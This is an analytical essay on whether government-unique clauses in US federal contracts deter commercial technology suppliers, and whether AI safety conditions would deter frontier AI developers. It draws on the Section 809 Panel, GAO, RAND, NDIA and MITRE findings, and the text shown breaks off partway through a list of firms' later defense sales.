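# Do government-unique contract clauses deter commercial technology suppliers, and would they deter frontier AI developers?

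## The argument that government-unique clauses drive suppliers away

A contract with a US federal agency usually contains terms that a law, an executive order or an agency policy requires and that a private customer would never ask for. Procurement specialists call them government-unique clauses. Reformers have argued for decades that these clauses keep commercial technology firms out of the federal market and leave agencies with a poorer choice of products. Critics now make the same argument against safety conditions in federal AI contracts, which require a developer to test, document, report on or limit a model to reduce the risk of serious harm. If the critics are right, a government that insists on such conditions could lose access to the best models.

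### How an agency buys a commercial product

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the Defense Department supplements with the DFARS. Part 12 of the FAR contains simplified rules for commercial products and services. Congress defined that category broadly. Under *Title 41—Public Contracts*, the procurement title of the US Code, a commercial product is one of a type that private organizations or the general public customarily use, and that someone has sold, leased, licensed or offered to the general public. Minor modifications for a federal customer do not disqualify it. Services qualify if firms sell them competitively and in substantial quantities, at catalog or market prices and on standard commercial terms.

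Larkfield, an invented firm, sells appointment-scheduling software to private hospitals for $100,000 a year each. A federal agency that runs hospitals wants the same software. Under the current text of Part 12, which the rule-writing FAR Council published in its *FAR Overhaul*, the agency must buy a commercial product if one meets its needs. Its contracting officer first checks the contracts that the government has already signed for all agencies to use. If the software isn't available through them and the purchase is worth $9 million or less, the officer posts a request for quotations, compares the replies and sends the winner a purchase order. If Larkfield wins, the order becomes a binding contract when Larkfield accepts it in writing or does a substantial part of the work. The price is normally fixed, and the agency takes the software under the license Larkfield usually offers the public,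 as far as federal law and the agency's needs allow.

So far this is close to an ordinary business sale. The difference is in what the officer attaches to the order. Part 12 includes a table of clauses that officers must insert wherever the conditions for each one apply, with a column for its source: statute, executive order or "other", a category that covers agency policy and regulation. One example of each:

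- **Buy American (statute).** The supplier delivers American-made goods unless its offer disclosed foreign ones.
- **Employment Eligibility Verification (executive order).** The supplier uses a federal online system to check that its workers may legally work in the United States.
- **Personal Identity Verification (other).** Supplier staff who need regular access to federal buildings or computer systems go through the government's own identity checks. The nearest private equivalent is a visitor's badge.

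The Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations (2018), usually called the Section 809 Panel, traced government-unique clauses to the government's two roles. Like a private hospital, the government is a buyer that cares about delivery and price, but unlike the hospital, it is also a sovereign that uses its contracts to pursue public policy.

The source of a clause determines who can remove it. An agency may waive or rewrite a clause in a commercial purchase only if the clause does not implement a statute or executive order, the contracting officer finds it inconsistent with customary commercial practice, and a senior official approves. To add a clause that is not in the table, the agency needs a formal deviation, unless its own supplement to the FAR already prescribes the clause.

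All of this is provisional, because nearly every agency has worked since 2025 under stopgap texts while the FAR Council rewrites the regulation. The Council published its proposed Part 12 on September 18, 2026, took comments until October 19 and gave no date for a final rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Ross Nodurft, who heads the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, welcomed the draft in FedScoop's *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026). The draft would replace the checklists with a label on each clause showing whether it applies to commercial purchases. The Council also plans to ask the public periodically whether clauses based on neither statute nor executive order should expire, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement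 FAR Overhaul* (2026). Those clauses would include any safety condition based only on agency policy.

### Who meets the clauses, and who can avoid them

Government-unique clauses can apply to a firm that never deals with an agency. Many clauses include a flow-down, which requires the main contractor to put the same clause in its contracts with subcontractors and suppliers. If Larkfield licensed its scheduling engine to a large contractor building a hospital system for the government, Larkfield's contract with that company would include some of the federal terms.

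Much of the research on deterrence concerns "nontraditional" contractors, which here means firms that have done little or no defense work under full government cost-accounting rules. The legal test in *Title 10—Armed Forces* is narrower. For at least a year before the Defense Department seeks offers, the entity must not have performed any defense contract or subcontract subject to full coverage under the Cost Accounting Standards, which govern how contractors measure their costs and assign them to contracts. Procurement lawyers Alex Major and Franklin Turner point out in *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (The Government Contractor, 2026) that the test does not limit size or revenue or require the firm to be new to defense. Commercial contracts are exempt from the standards, so a very large company can sell to the Pentagon for years and remain nontraditional. The test also applies to each legal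 entity separately, so one corporate family can include both traditional and nontraditional contractors.

The nontraditional label has been worth money since December 2025, when Congress exempted nontraditional contractors from defense rules on certified cost data, allowable costs and contractors' business systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, lists Microsoft as nontraditional in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), with $1.7 billion in defense obligations over four years. A study that finds many nontraditional firms under a reformed procedure therefore does not by itself show that any of them are new to defense work.

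Those obligations came through other transaction agreements, which are Defense Department agreements outside the FAR. Most standard clauses do not apply to them, and the two sides can start from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". Congress first allowed them in 1989, for research, and later extended them to prototypes and production, partly to attract companies that would refuse a standard contract. The department can use one for a prototype only if at least one of four conditions holds:

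- a nontraditional contractor or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- parties other than the federal government pay a share of the cost, at least a third according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2019);
- a senior official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

An established arms manufacturer can qualify under three of the four.

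### Deterrence and four other responses

In the strict sense, a clause deters a supplier only if it causes the supplier to stop selling to government, or never start, when it would otherwise have done so.

Suppose the hospital agency, under its own policy, adds a clause requiring Larkfield to keep records of everyone who works on its code and open them to federal auditors. Compliance would cost $15,000 a year. Larkfield dislikes the clause and could respond in at least five ways.

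| Response | What Larkfield does | What federal award records show |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Sends no quotation, though it would have done so without the clause | Nothing |
| Charging more | Quotes $115,000 instead of $100,000 | A sale by Larkfield, at a price that looks high only beside its private contracts |
| Separate government unit | Founds Larkfield Federal, which alone keeps the records | A sale by what appears to be a new company |
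| Selling through a reseller | Licenses the software to a firm that holds the federal contract | A sale by the reseller, perhaps with no mention of Larkfield |
| Negotiating the clause away | Persuades the agency to drop or rewrite it | An ordinary sale; only the contract text shows the change |

The records do not show why a company is absent. Larkfield would be missing if the clauses deterred it, but also if it never saw the request or its engineers were busy with private customers. A researcher who searches for the company by name will also count it as missing if it sells through a reseller, even though federal hospitals are running its software. If Larkfield sets up a separate unit, the researcher may record one absent firm and one new entrant, even though the same supplier has been selling throughout.

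Surveys avoid the blank by asking companies directly, but a company can call a clause a barrier and still sign the contract. Larkfield's chief executive could truthfully call the record-keeping clause a barrier to federal work in all five cases, even if the firm had grumbled, absorbed the $15,000 and signed. A more general question also mixes in other complaints. In its summary of *Military Acquisitions* (2017), GAO reported that many nontraditional companies find defense business "expensive, slow, and cumbersome", which includes at least two complaints besides price and doesn't show whether the companies sold anything.

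In four of the five cases the agency gets its software, so the clause has not driven the supplier away. The agency may pay 15 percent more, which may be a good reason to scrap the clause.

### The argument in five premises

Nodurft's warning in FedScoop is that a botched rewrite would preserve a "slow, clause-heavy buying process" for another generation, with AI among the things that agencies would buy under it. He was writing about procurement rules in general and did not discuss safety conditions. Getting from his kind of complaint to a prediction about AI companies takes several more steps, and the full argument runs like this:

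1. Government-unique clauses are numerous and costly.
2. Commercial firms stay away because of them, and not for other reasons.
3. What is true of the accumulated clauses is true of one more.
4. AI safety conditions resemble those clauses.
5. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, resemble the firms that stayed away.

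The conclusion is that if agencies attach safety conditions to their AI contracts, frontier developers will stay out of the federal market or leave it. The argument holds only if all five premises are true, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Counting clauses is easy but does little to establish premise 1, because some clauses cost a software company nothing, such as those on aerosols, foams and US-flag ships in Part 12's table. Company accounts would be better evidence if they showed how much more a firm spends on complying than it would have spent anyway to satisfy private customers. They would also need to include spillover cost, which is the cost a government clause imposes on a supplier's other business, for example when a firm has to change how it builds a product for everyone.

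Premise 2 is a causal claim, and many other causes could explain why suppliers stay away. According to GAO's 2019 report, the Defense Department was an unattractive customer because of concerns about intellectual property, the time it takes to award a contract, and the need for a special cost-accounting system. The accounting requirement clearly comes from government-unique rules, but slow awards mostly do not, and the intellectual property concerns may or may not. GAO later described the complexity and cost of government-unique terms as "one of multiple barriers". The best test would be to remove the clauses, change nothing else, and count the firms that then came in. Other transaction agreements only approximate this test because they can also change who negotiates and how fast.

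The reformers' own case raises a difficulty for premise 3. The Section 809 Panel wrote that the "collective, rather than individual" effect of the clauses pushed companies away. That is a reasonable claim about many small burdens together, but it does not show what adding one more would do. Most firms might not notice it, while a few for which federal work is barely worthwhile could decide against it. A single clause might also be burdensome enough to deter firms by itself. Distinguishing these possibilities requires cases in which the government added one identifiable clause and suppliers then signed, bargained or left, rather than evidence of the clauses' combined effect.

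Premise 4 depends on whether the conditions resemble government-unique clauses in whatever way makes those clauses deter suppliers. If a condition requires a developer to run dangerous-capability tests before release, and the developer already runs them for its own reasons or because another law requires it, the condition adds little beyond some paperwork and perhaps some legal liability. A condition that required the developer to build a separate version of the model for government would be much closer to the clauses that reformers complain about. Assessing the premise therefore requires comparing the wording of actual conditions with what developers already do and what they already promise other customers.

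Premise 5 concerns how much federal work is worth to the companies, whether they already have the staff to handle its rules, and how they have responded when agencies proposed unwelcome terms. Larkfield could ignore the federal market without anyone noticing. If a developer that already sells to agencies were deterred, it would give up existing business, which outsiders can observe far more easily than a decision not to send a quotation.

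## What the Section 809 Panel found

Critics of government-unique clauses point out that their number has almost tripled since 1995, a figure that comes from the Section 809 Panel. Congress created the panel in section 809 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016. The act required the Secretary of Defense to appoint at least nine procurement experts to review defense purchasing rules "with a view toward streamlining" them and recommend which to amend or repeal. The panel therefore began from the assumption that the rules needed cutting, although Congress also asked it to protect the financial and ethical integrity of defense purchasing.

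The commissioners started work in August 2016. They published an interim report in May 2017, then a three-volume report in January 2018, June 2018 and January 2019. The panel made 98 recommendations in more than 2,000 pages. Its case against government-unique clauses in commercial buying is mainly in Recommendation 2, in the first volume, and Recommendation 92, in the last. Most of the recommendations are about other subjects, such as budgets, audits and the training of procurement staff.

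### Whom the panel heard from

Besides reading the rules, the panel heard from officials, trade associations and companies at its regular meetings. In March 2017, two Johnson & Johnson representatives spoke about government practices in commercial purchases. An executive from the metals company Arconic spoke that June about how defense regulations affect commercial suppliers, and Apple's director of government business development spoke in August about selling in the federal market. The panel's teams also met with or interviewed about 170 organizations. The panel's list of them includes Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and Symantec, as well as large arms manufacturers, consultancies, government offices and more than a dozen law firms.

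That is a wide range of people who know the system well, but it is not a survey. In its two recommendations on clauses, the panel did not count how many companies made each complaint. It called the large number of terms unique to government business "a consistent theme" in its discussions, and said it had heard in particular from commercial companies "doing or considering doing business" with the Defense Department. Larkfield, the invented software firm, would not have been among them if it had ruled out federal work years earlier, and the reasons of such firms matter most to the argument.

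### The 1994 law that was supposed to stop the growth

Congress had already tried to keep clauses out of commercial purchases. The panel reported that in the early 1990s a fairly simple contract for a commercial product could easily contain 50 or more clauses, which contracting officers inserted because of the contract's dollar value or some other criterion unrelated to the product. An earlier advisory panel recommended relief from such clauses in 1993, and Congress adopted much of its advice in the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994.

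The act treated old and new laws differently. For laws already in force, it told the rule writers to put two lists in the FAR, one of laws that would no longer apply to commercial purchases and one of clauses that still might. For procurement laws passed after October 13, 1994, it reversed the default. A new law would not apply to commercial purchases unless at least one of these conditions held:

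- the law provides for criminal or civil penalties;
- the law cites the 1994 provision and says that it applies to commercial purchases anyway;
- the FAR Council determines in writing that exempting commercial purchases would not be in the government's best interest.

The FAR also allowed agencies to add their own requirements only if they were implementing an agency-specific statute or had the approval of a senior procurement official. In the fiscal 2017 defense authorization act, Congress set up a similar filter for rules specific to the Defense Department, with a cutoff date of January 1, 2015. This one covered executive orders and department policies as well as statutes.

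The third condition left room for many exceptions, because it let the people who write the clauses decide when the default should not apply.

### What the panel counted

The panel checked how well the filter had worked by comparing the clauses that could apply to commercial purchases in October 1995, when the act took effect, with those that could apply in 2017.

| | 1995 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| **All clauses that may apply** | **57** | **165** |
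| In the FAR | 34 | 80 |
| In the DFARS | 23 | 85 |
| Based on statute | 57 | 122 |
| Based on executive order | 0 | 20 |
| Based on agency policy or regulation | 0 | 23 |
| FAR clauses that a main contractor selling commercial products must flow down | 4 | 22 |

The Defense Department's supplement accounts for 62 of the 108 extra clauses. The flow-down figure covers only the FAR, so it probably understates the number of clauses that reach a defense subcontractor. The panel also found that the number of clauses that flow down to commercial subcontractors when the main contract is not commercial rose from 4 to 20. Larkfield would be in this position if it licensed its scheduling engine to a company building a custom hospital system for the government.

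The growth is clearly large, but the table is inexact, and its total is more reliable than its split by origin. The panel took its 1995 DFARS figure from a single clause that lists other clauses, and its 2017 figure from the section listing the clauses and solicitation provisions for contracting officers to use. That change of source may explain part of the jump from 23 to 85. The 1995 count of zero for executive orders is also odd, because the main FAR list in the count has "Statutes and Executive Orders" in its title.

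A bigger limitation is that 165 counts the clauses an officer may have to choose from, and no single contract contains them all. The panel said this plainly about the 80 FAR clauses. But the complaint that led to the 1994 act was about the number of clauses in one simple contract, which could be 50 or more. Recommendation 2 gives no comparable number for 2017, so the panel's count doesn't show whether an order for hospital software carries more clauses now than it would have in 1993. The panel did offer an anecdote about an individual purchase, opening Recommendation 35 with a post by Vern Edwards on an online procurement forum about a 47-page solicitation for at most $18,000 worth of furniture. Edwards guessed that it incorporated another 500 pages by reference.

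A shorter list of clauses does not always mean a lighter burden. In 1994, Congress removed the clauses for some laws from commercial contracts but left the laws themselves in force. The panel gave the Fly American rules on air travel as an example, and said it was unclear how removing only the clause would relieve the contractor of anything.

### How the clauses got past the filter

The panel then checked each of the 165 clauses against the criteria that Congress had set.

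| Basis for applying the clause to commercial purchases | FAR | DFARS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets one of the criteria set by Congress | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Officials determined in writing that it should apply | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Neither | 66 | 71 | 137 |

Officials had therefore written down a reason for 22 of the clauses, and Congress's own tests covered another six. This is the panel's best-documented finding. It shows that for nearly all of the 122 clauses "based on statute", Congress passed a law without saying that it should apply to commercial purchases, and the rule writers applied it to them.

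Some of the 137 clauses never needed a justification, though, and the panel did not say how many. The 1994 filter covers only later laws, and the panel acknowledged that older statutes continue to apply until somebody removes them. Of the 34 FAR clauses on the 1995 list, 28 were still listed in 2017, and most of those presumably implement laws older than the filter. The defense filter goes back only to 2015, and the panel said only that "an argument can be made" that the 1994 filter covered defense-only statutes.

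### From more clauses to fewer suppliers

The panel concluded that the "aggregate effect" of the clauses creates cost, complexity and risk that discourage commercial firms from taking part in defense work. It based this mainly on what companies had told it. In Recommendation 92, the panel wrote that companies feared "hidden compliance traps" and the overhead of keeping up with the terms, a cost it described as "not readily measurable".

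In neither recommendation did the panel estimate how many firms had left or stayed out because of clauses, or what a typical firm spent on them. The first volume does contain some figures on shrinking supplier numbers, in a passage on declining competition:

- A think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, was about to report a substantial fall in the number of companies holding contracts directly with the Defense Department between 2011 and 2015.
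- The number of small businesses registered to sell to the federal government had dropped by more than 100,000.
- Defense contract actions with small businesses had fallen by about 70 percent between fiscal 2011 and fiscal 2014.

The panel did not link these large declines to the clause count. It took all three figures from other people's work and mentioned mergers in the same passage. It also blamed slow contract awards, which it said had put some companies out of business. For that claim it cited only a meeting on June 22, 2017, where the speakers included a drone maker and several small technology firms from a San Diego business network. The timing also offers little evidence of a link, because the clause count covers 22 years and the supplier figures cover three or four.

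The panel's most quoted explanation is that the "collective, rather than individual" effect of the clauses pushed companies away from defense business "or into government-unique business entities". This describes the situation before the 1994 act, and only pushing companies away from defense business is deterrence in the strict sense.

The panel gave a plausible explanation of why firms set up such entities. A firm that sells to both markets spreads the cost of compliance over all its customers, including private ones who gain nothing from it. To avoid this, many firms create a separate legal entity that serves only the government and charges the government for the overhead. A supplier that has to change how it manufactures a product may face an even larger cost, especially if the change disrupts production for private customers. The panel gave no dollar figures for any of these costs.

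The panel was also inconsistent about whether the harm comes from the clauses together or from each one. The introduction to its first volume said that all 165 clauses "act as barriers" to commercial purchases. Recommendation 2 said, much more plausibly, that they serve a worthwhile purpose and can often be justified "in a vacuum".

### What the panel wanted done

In Recommendation 2, the panel asked the rule writers to strike nearly all of the clauses from the lists for commercial purchases, including the six that met Congress's criteria, and to move a few others into the FAR's general commercial terms. It also asked Congress to drop the exception for laws with penalties and to end the power of the FAR Council and the Defense Department to override the default. A government-unique clause would then have applied to commercial suppliers only if Congress had explicitly said so. An agency that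 wanted a standard safety clause in its commercial AI purchases would have had to ask Congress for one.

The panel accepted that the government would lose some worthwhile requirements. It predicted the change would make "a substantial difference" to firms selling only commercial products and to those not yet selling to the government, many of which had deliberately avoided the complexity. It didn't estimate how many firms would start selling to the government or compare the likely gain with any benefits of the clauses.

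A year later, in Recommendation 92, the panel asked Congress to repeal two orders from the defense acts for fiscal 2018 and 2019. These required the FAR Council and its Defense Department counterpart to review their past decisions to apply laws to commercial purchases, and to propose exemptions unless they found a specific reason not to. The panel argued that the orders did not address the problem, because the councils would be reviewing their own decisions with no new criteria and could keep applying whichever laws they chose.

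In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2008, Congress told the Department of Defense to minimize government-unique clauses in commercial contracts, but the panel could not find anything the department had done as a result. This may be because the act let the department keep any clause "authorized by law or regulation", which covers almost every clause in the acquisition regulations. In the act for fiscal 2016, Congress asked for a report on the defense-unique laws that apply to commercial purchases. The department delivered it in June 2016, and the panel knew of no action that followed.

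The panel also made a milder proposal about subcontractors. It wanted fewer clauses to flow down to commercial subcontracts and the remaining ones gathered in one place where a supplier could find them, according to *Section 809 Panel*, a client note from the law firm Pillsbury by Massoudi, Mullaney and colleagues. It also suggested that the department deal with many supply-chain risks by writing specific requirements into the contracts concerned instead of using a standard clause for everyone. Massoudi and colleagues report that the panel called the mass of clauses a "real or perceived" barrier to entry. If the barrier is partly perceived, a single readable list might remove some of it without repealing any clauses.

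### Two critics who wanted the same thing

Bill Greenwalt, a Republican, and Peter Levine, a Democrat, helped write the 1994 act. Both worked on the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee and later held senior posts at the Pentagon. In *What The 809 Panel Didn't Quite Get Right*, they agreed with the panel that clauses had multiplied and that officials had barely used their powers to waive them, but they objected to almost every part of the panel's proposed solution.

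The panel also reported that the government signed 476 contracts under its simplified commercial procedures in 1996 and nearly 13 million, worth almost $75 billion, in 2011. Commercial buying grew enormously while clauses were being added, so the rise from 57 to 165 clauses did not stop the government from buying commercial products on a huge scale. This fits awkwardly with the simplest version of the deterrence argument but doesn't refute it, since the procedures were brand new in 1996, the number of contracts is not the number of suppliers, and growth might have been faster with fewer clauses.

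Their first complaint was about method. They had expected the panel to go through the rules one at a time, identify the requirements that should not apply to commercial products, and explain why in each case. Congress had asked for something similar, a final report that included a history of each acquisition regulation and a recommendation to keep, change or repeal it. The panel did trace the parts of the FAR and DFARS to their legal origins, and it sorted the commercial clauses into tables by source. But it proposed striking the clauses by category, without arguing the merits of each.

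Because the panel did not examine the clauses individually, its findings don't show which ones cause the problems. The panel's reasoning suggests a fair defense of this approach. If every clause looks reasonable by itself, a review that takes them one at a time will keep nearly all of them. But an individual review might have found that ten clauses caused most of the complaints and the rest were unnecessary but harmless, which would have been far more useful for judging a proposed new clause.

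The critics' other main objection was to the panel's plan to abolish the commercial category. In Recommendation 35, the panel proposed replacing it with products that are "readily available" and products that are readily available with customization. A product would count as "defense-unique" if the Defense Department had paid for any of its development to meet a defense need. Greenwalt and Levine thought these definitions overlapped badly. An F-16 fighter could count as readily available because the government can order one without changes, while the first federal dollar spent on turning a Boeing 767 airliner into a military tanker could make the whole aircraft defense-unique. Commercial software almost always needs some modification for military use, so it could end up under the full set of defense terms, and some commercial firms might have faced many more clauses under a plan meant to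 free them from clauses.

They preferred to keep the existing definitions and add a category for anything a company develops entirely with its own money, even if only the military would ever want it. They argued that commercial companies may be willing to sell the Pentagon their standard products but will refuse to adapt them, because adaptation could trigger government-unique requirements. Larkfield might sell its standard scheduling software to a military hospital but refuse to build a version for field hospitals. Contract records would show Larkfield as a willing commercial supplier and would not include the refusal.

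Greenwalt and Levine gave no numbers to support this or their statement that some innovative companies won't work with the Defense Department at all. They also blamed things other than clauses, including the department's traditional approach to pricing and its Inspector General's insistence on cost data for commercial contracts. They mentioned one company that went to court to make the department consider its commercial product.

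### What has changed since 2019

The panel's last volume lists two sections of the fiscal 2019 defense act as responses to Recommendation 2, with three rulemaking cases under way to carry out the changes. One of those sections ordered a review, but in the same volume the panel asked Congress to repeal that order. In its interim report, the panel had also proposed dropping two smaller items, a requirement that contractors use recycled paper and a clause about texting while driving. Congress left both to the executive branch, and 20 months later the panel had no action to report on either.

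The rewrite of the FAR since 2025 is a much bigger change. The figure of 165 describes the rules of 2017, so it is out of date as a measure of today's burden. Updating it would require repeating the panel's count on the clause table in the current Part 12 and on the defense supplement.

Even then, the count would miss some of what Congress has done. In December 2025, Congress exempted nontraditional contractors from rules that can remain in force for everyone else. A law of this kind can reduce the burden on one group of firms without removing any clauses from the list.

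The FAR Council's planned expiry reviews could directly reduce the number of clauses, but they would cover only clauses based on neither statute nor executive order. In 2017, these made up 23 of the 165 clauses the panel counted.

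## What companies say in interviews and surveys

The Section 809 Panel reported what companies told it but did not count the complaints. Other researchers have interviewed or surveyed companies about why the Pentagon is hard to sell to. Their results bear mainly on the argument's second premise, that firms stay away because of the clauses rather than for other reasons. Companies complain about government-unique terms, but they complain more about slow and complicated buying procedures. Most of the companies that responded already had some government business.

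### Two sets of interviews

In 2017, after a Senate report called for a review, GAO interviewed 12 innovative companies that did not typically sell to the Defense Department. It chose them by size, by how much defense business they had and by the type of technology they produced. It discussed with them the challenges of doing business with the department and sorted the answers into six groups:

- the complexity of the department's process
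- concerns about intellectual property rights
- an unstable budget
- government-specific contract terms and conditions
- long contracting timelines
- inexperienced contracting staff

GAO's summary lists the six challenges without ranking them. Only one is about contract terms as such, and removing every government-unique clause would not fix late congressional budgets or contracting officers' inexperience.

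Company representatives said the challenges together led companies either to avoid defense business or to think their resources would be better spent on commercial customers. Avoiding the business is deterrence in the strict sense, but these accounts do not show how much of it the contract terms caused. GAO also combined two decisions, whether to sell existing products to the department and whether to develop them further for military use. As Greenwalt and Levine argued, a firm may be willing to do the first but not the second.

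RAND, a nonprofit research organization, had already done a larger set of interviews for *Identifying and Eliminating Barriers Faced by Nontraditional Department of Defense Suppliers* (Cox, Moore and Grammich, 2014). In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2011, Congress ordered a review of barriers to new suppliers, and the Pentagon's Office of Small Business Programs sponsored the work. "Nontraditional" here means a firm with less than $500,000 in defense contracts in a year. This definition is unrelated to cost-accounting rules and includes a great many small businesses.

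RAND picked three industries that the Pentagon had repeatedly named as important to future technology: navigation and detection instruments, custom computer programming, and research and development outside biotechnology. It then took firms from the government's register of vendors, grouped them by how much of their business was in those industries, and sampled at random within each group. It contacted 141 firms, and 16 (about 11 percent) agreed to talk. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and interviewers asked about broad areas and raised particular barriers only if there was time.

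The four most common complaints, starting with the most frequent, were:

1. Firms could not reach defense officials or get detailed answers from them. One owner said, "you cannot talk to a contracting officer."
2. Bidding was complex and expensive.
3. Contract administration caused extra work and delays. Correcting an error could take years, and audit backlogs held up final payments.
4. Funding took a long time to arrive, and the government sometimes canceled it after awarding the contract.

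Fewer than half of the interviewees mentioned anything else. A few objected to timekeeping and accounting rules that only the Pentagon imposes, and some said officials had made their technical ideas public during bidding. RAND also summarized five earlier reviews, which showed a similar pattern. Four listed cumbersome bidding, four listed poor communication, three listed the loss of intellectual property, and two listed the Pentagon's unique cost-accounting procedures.

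This probably understates the role of clauses. RAND's interviewees said that to write a winning bid they had to know the FAR as well as a contracting officer does, which takes years. A shorter FAR would be easier to learn, so some complaints about the complexity of bidding are complaints about the number of rules.

RAND also interviewed three of the 19 defense officials it approached. They agreed that bidders needed to know the FAR that well, but insisted that contracting staff do return calls. They also thought accounting rules were unlikely to trouble small suppliers, because most contracts are too small to require a certified accounting system. RAND thought that suppliers' mistaken belief that the rules apply to them is itself a barrier. That seems right, but repealing the rules would be an odd way to correct a misunderstanding about who they cover.

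### The 25-person proposal

Reformers often quote a comparison from GAO's study. One of the 12 companies reviewed its own costs and found that preparing a proposal for a defense contract took 25 full-time employees, 12 months and millions of dollars. Preparing one for a commercial contract for a similar product took three part-time employees, two months and thousands of dollars.

In GAO's example, the defense proposal took 300 months of staff time and the commercial one took fewer than six, a difference of more than 50 times. RAND's interviewees reported much smaller differences. They estimated that winning a defense contract took 10 to 500 percent more resources than winning a commercial one, or at most six times as much, and that a bid cost between $25,000 and $1 million. RAND's firms were mostly tiny, with a median revenue of $1.5 million a year, and presumably bid for smaller jobs. Even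 so, GAO's example looks like an extreme case, and GAO presented it as the experience of one company.

It also measures the cost of preparing a bid, which is the wrong cost for an argument about clauses. A company pays that cost whether it wins or loses, but pays to comply with most clauses only if it wins. If each federal quotation costs Larkfield $10,000 in staff time and it wins one in five, it spends $50,000 on quotations for each contract it wins. That is more than three years of the $15,000 annual cost of complying with the record-keeping clause. Deleting the clause would save Larkfield $15,000 a year but barely reduce the $50,000.

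The two costs sometimes overlap. In *Vital Signs 2024*, the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), which represents defense companies, called the requirement for certified cost or pricing data especially cumbersome for members of all sizes. This government-unique rule costs a bidder money before the award, because the bidder has to assemble and certify the data. It may account for some of those 25 employees. Since the 2025 exemption for nontraditional contractors, however, a company like the one in GAO's example might spend less on a bid.

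### The large surveys

NDIA's annual *Vital Signs* series gives a rough ranking of complaints. For *Vital Signs 2024* (2024), NDIA polled its members and government employees in late 2023 and received 1,397 responses, including 829 from outside government. About half of those 829 came from small businesses. NDIA asked all respondents to name the most pressing issues facing the defense industry. The ranking is rough because respondents chose to answer a trade association's poll, and because the industry's problems may differ from the reasons a particular company would give for not bidding.

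Later figures come from two articles in NDIA's magazine: *Defense Industrial Base Continues to Face Headwinds, NDIA Report Says* (Heckmann 2025) and *Vital Signs 2026* (Stewart 2026). The table also includes a survey by MITRE, a nonprofit that works with the Defense Department. The NDIA percentages are for respondents outside government. A dash means there was no separate category or the published summary gives no figure.

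| Study | Complex process or bidding | Slow timelines | Unstable budgets | Intellectual property | Contract terms or compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2014 (16 firms) | 2nd | 4th | Less common | Less common | Less common (accounting rules) |
| GAO, 2017 (12 firms) | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| NDIA, 2024 | 1st (70%) | Combined with complexity | 2nd (63%) | Joint 8th (26%) | 5th (40%) |
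| NDIA, 2025 | 1st (64%) | Combined with complexity | 2nd (61%) | – | 23%, but doubtful |
| NDIA, 2026 | 1st (66%) | Combined with complexity | 2nd (55%) | – | 3rd (50%) |
| MITRE, 2026 | 1st (54%) | – | – | – | – |

NDIA's category for contract terms, "burden and risk of compliance with government contracting requirements", is broader than clauses in commercial purchases, since it would include the accounting and pricing rules for custom weapons. Even so, it has never ranked first or second.

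Stewart describes the jump in compliance concerns from 23 to 50 percent in a single year as one of two major changes, but the 23 percent may be a mistake. Stewart also says 58 percent of private respondents named supply chains in 2025, while Heckmann gives 54 percent for private respondents and 58 percent for government ones. If Stewart took the 58 percent from the government column by accident, the 23 percent may have come from there too. The rise from 40 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in 2026 doesn't depend on the doubtful number, but it is a rough comparison because NDIA changed the possible answers. An unclear demand signal, which 48 percent chose in 2026, was not an option in 2024.

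In the 2024 survey, NDIA also asked private respondents which steps would best improve industry's ability to work with the Pentagon. The top answer, chosen by 65 percent, was a clear and consistent demand signal through contracts. Only 27 percent chose a risk-based approach to compliance and sourcing restrictions, which ranked eighth of the ten named options. Companies that saw clauses as their main obstacle would presumably have ranked it higher. But most respondents were already in the defense market and had probably adapted to the clauses.

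Smaller firms mind compliance slightly more. Seeds (2024), in *NDIA Policy Update*, listed the significant difficulties of small and nontraditional companies. Compliance came fourth at 45 percent, behind procurement processes, federal budgets and a lack of institutional support for small businesses. Seeds also described intellectual property as a barrier to entry, with reasoning close to a participation condition, which tests whether federal work is worth its costs. A company fears losing its "crown jewels" and therefore its future commercial sales, and the government's order is too small to justify the risk. For a firm with a large private business, this spillover cost could easily matter more than paperwork.

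MITRE's *2026 State of Warfighting Acquisition Survey* reached beyond one association's members. The polling firm Atomik Research surveyed 1,235 people online in March 2026, after screening them by industry and job. Of these, 623 worked in the private sector, for established contractors, nontraditional contractors or companies hoping to become contractors. The rest worked for the government, universities, think tanks or nonprofits. MITRE asked everyone what contributed most to nontraditional contractors' difficulties, so many of the answers are opinions about companies the respondents don't work for.

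In MITRE's survey, the most common answer was the inflexibility or complexity of the process, which 54 percent of respondents chose. About a third chose cost-type contracts, under which the government reimburses a contractor's costs and therefore wants to inspect them. Of the top three answers, this is the closest to a complaint about government-unique terms.

MITRE's results also show how much answers can depend on the way a question is framed. In its 2025 survey of 1,004 respondents, 76 percent said that excessive barriers were likely to discourage nontraditional contractors from entering the defense market or drive them out. A year later, 77 percent said that qualified nontraditional contractors were likely to take part despite the barriers. The Pentagon had announced large reforms in between, and 79 percent of respondents expected these to reduce barriers, but the share complaining about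 complexity had fallen by only three points. I think respondents in either year would have agreed both that the barriers are discouraging and that good companies will put up with them.

### Complaints and actual sales

Inside Defense, a trade news service, named five of the companies that GAO interviewed in 2017: Amazon Web Services, Cylance, Liquid Robotics, Microsoft and Palantir. GAO had picked them because they did limited work with the Pentagon. At least three of them went on to do a great deal:

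- **Amazon Web Services.** In December 2022, the Defense Department chose it as one of four suppliers, alongside Google, Microsoft and Oracle, for cloud-computing contracts worth up to $9 billion in total.
- **Microsoft.** Besides its share of the cloud work, it received the $1.7 billion in defense obligations that GAO later counted under other transaction agreements.
- **Palantir.** In 2025, the Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of the company's software and services over ten years.

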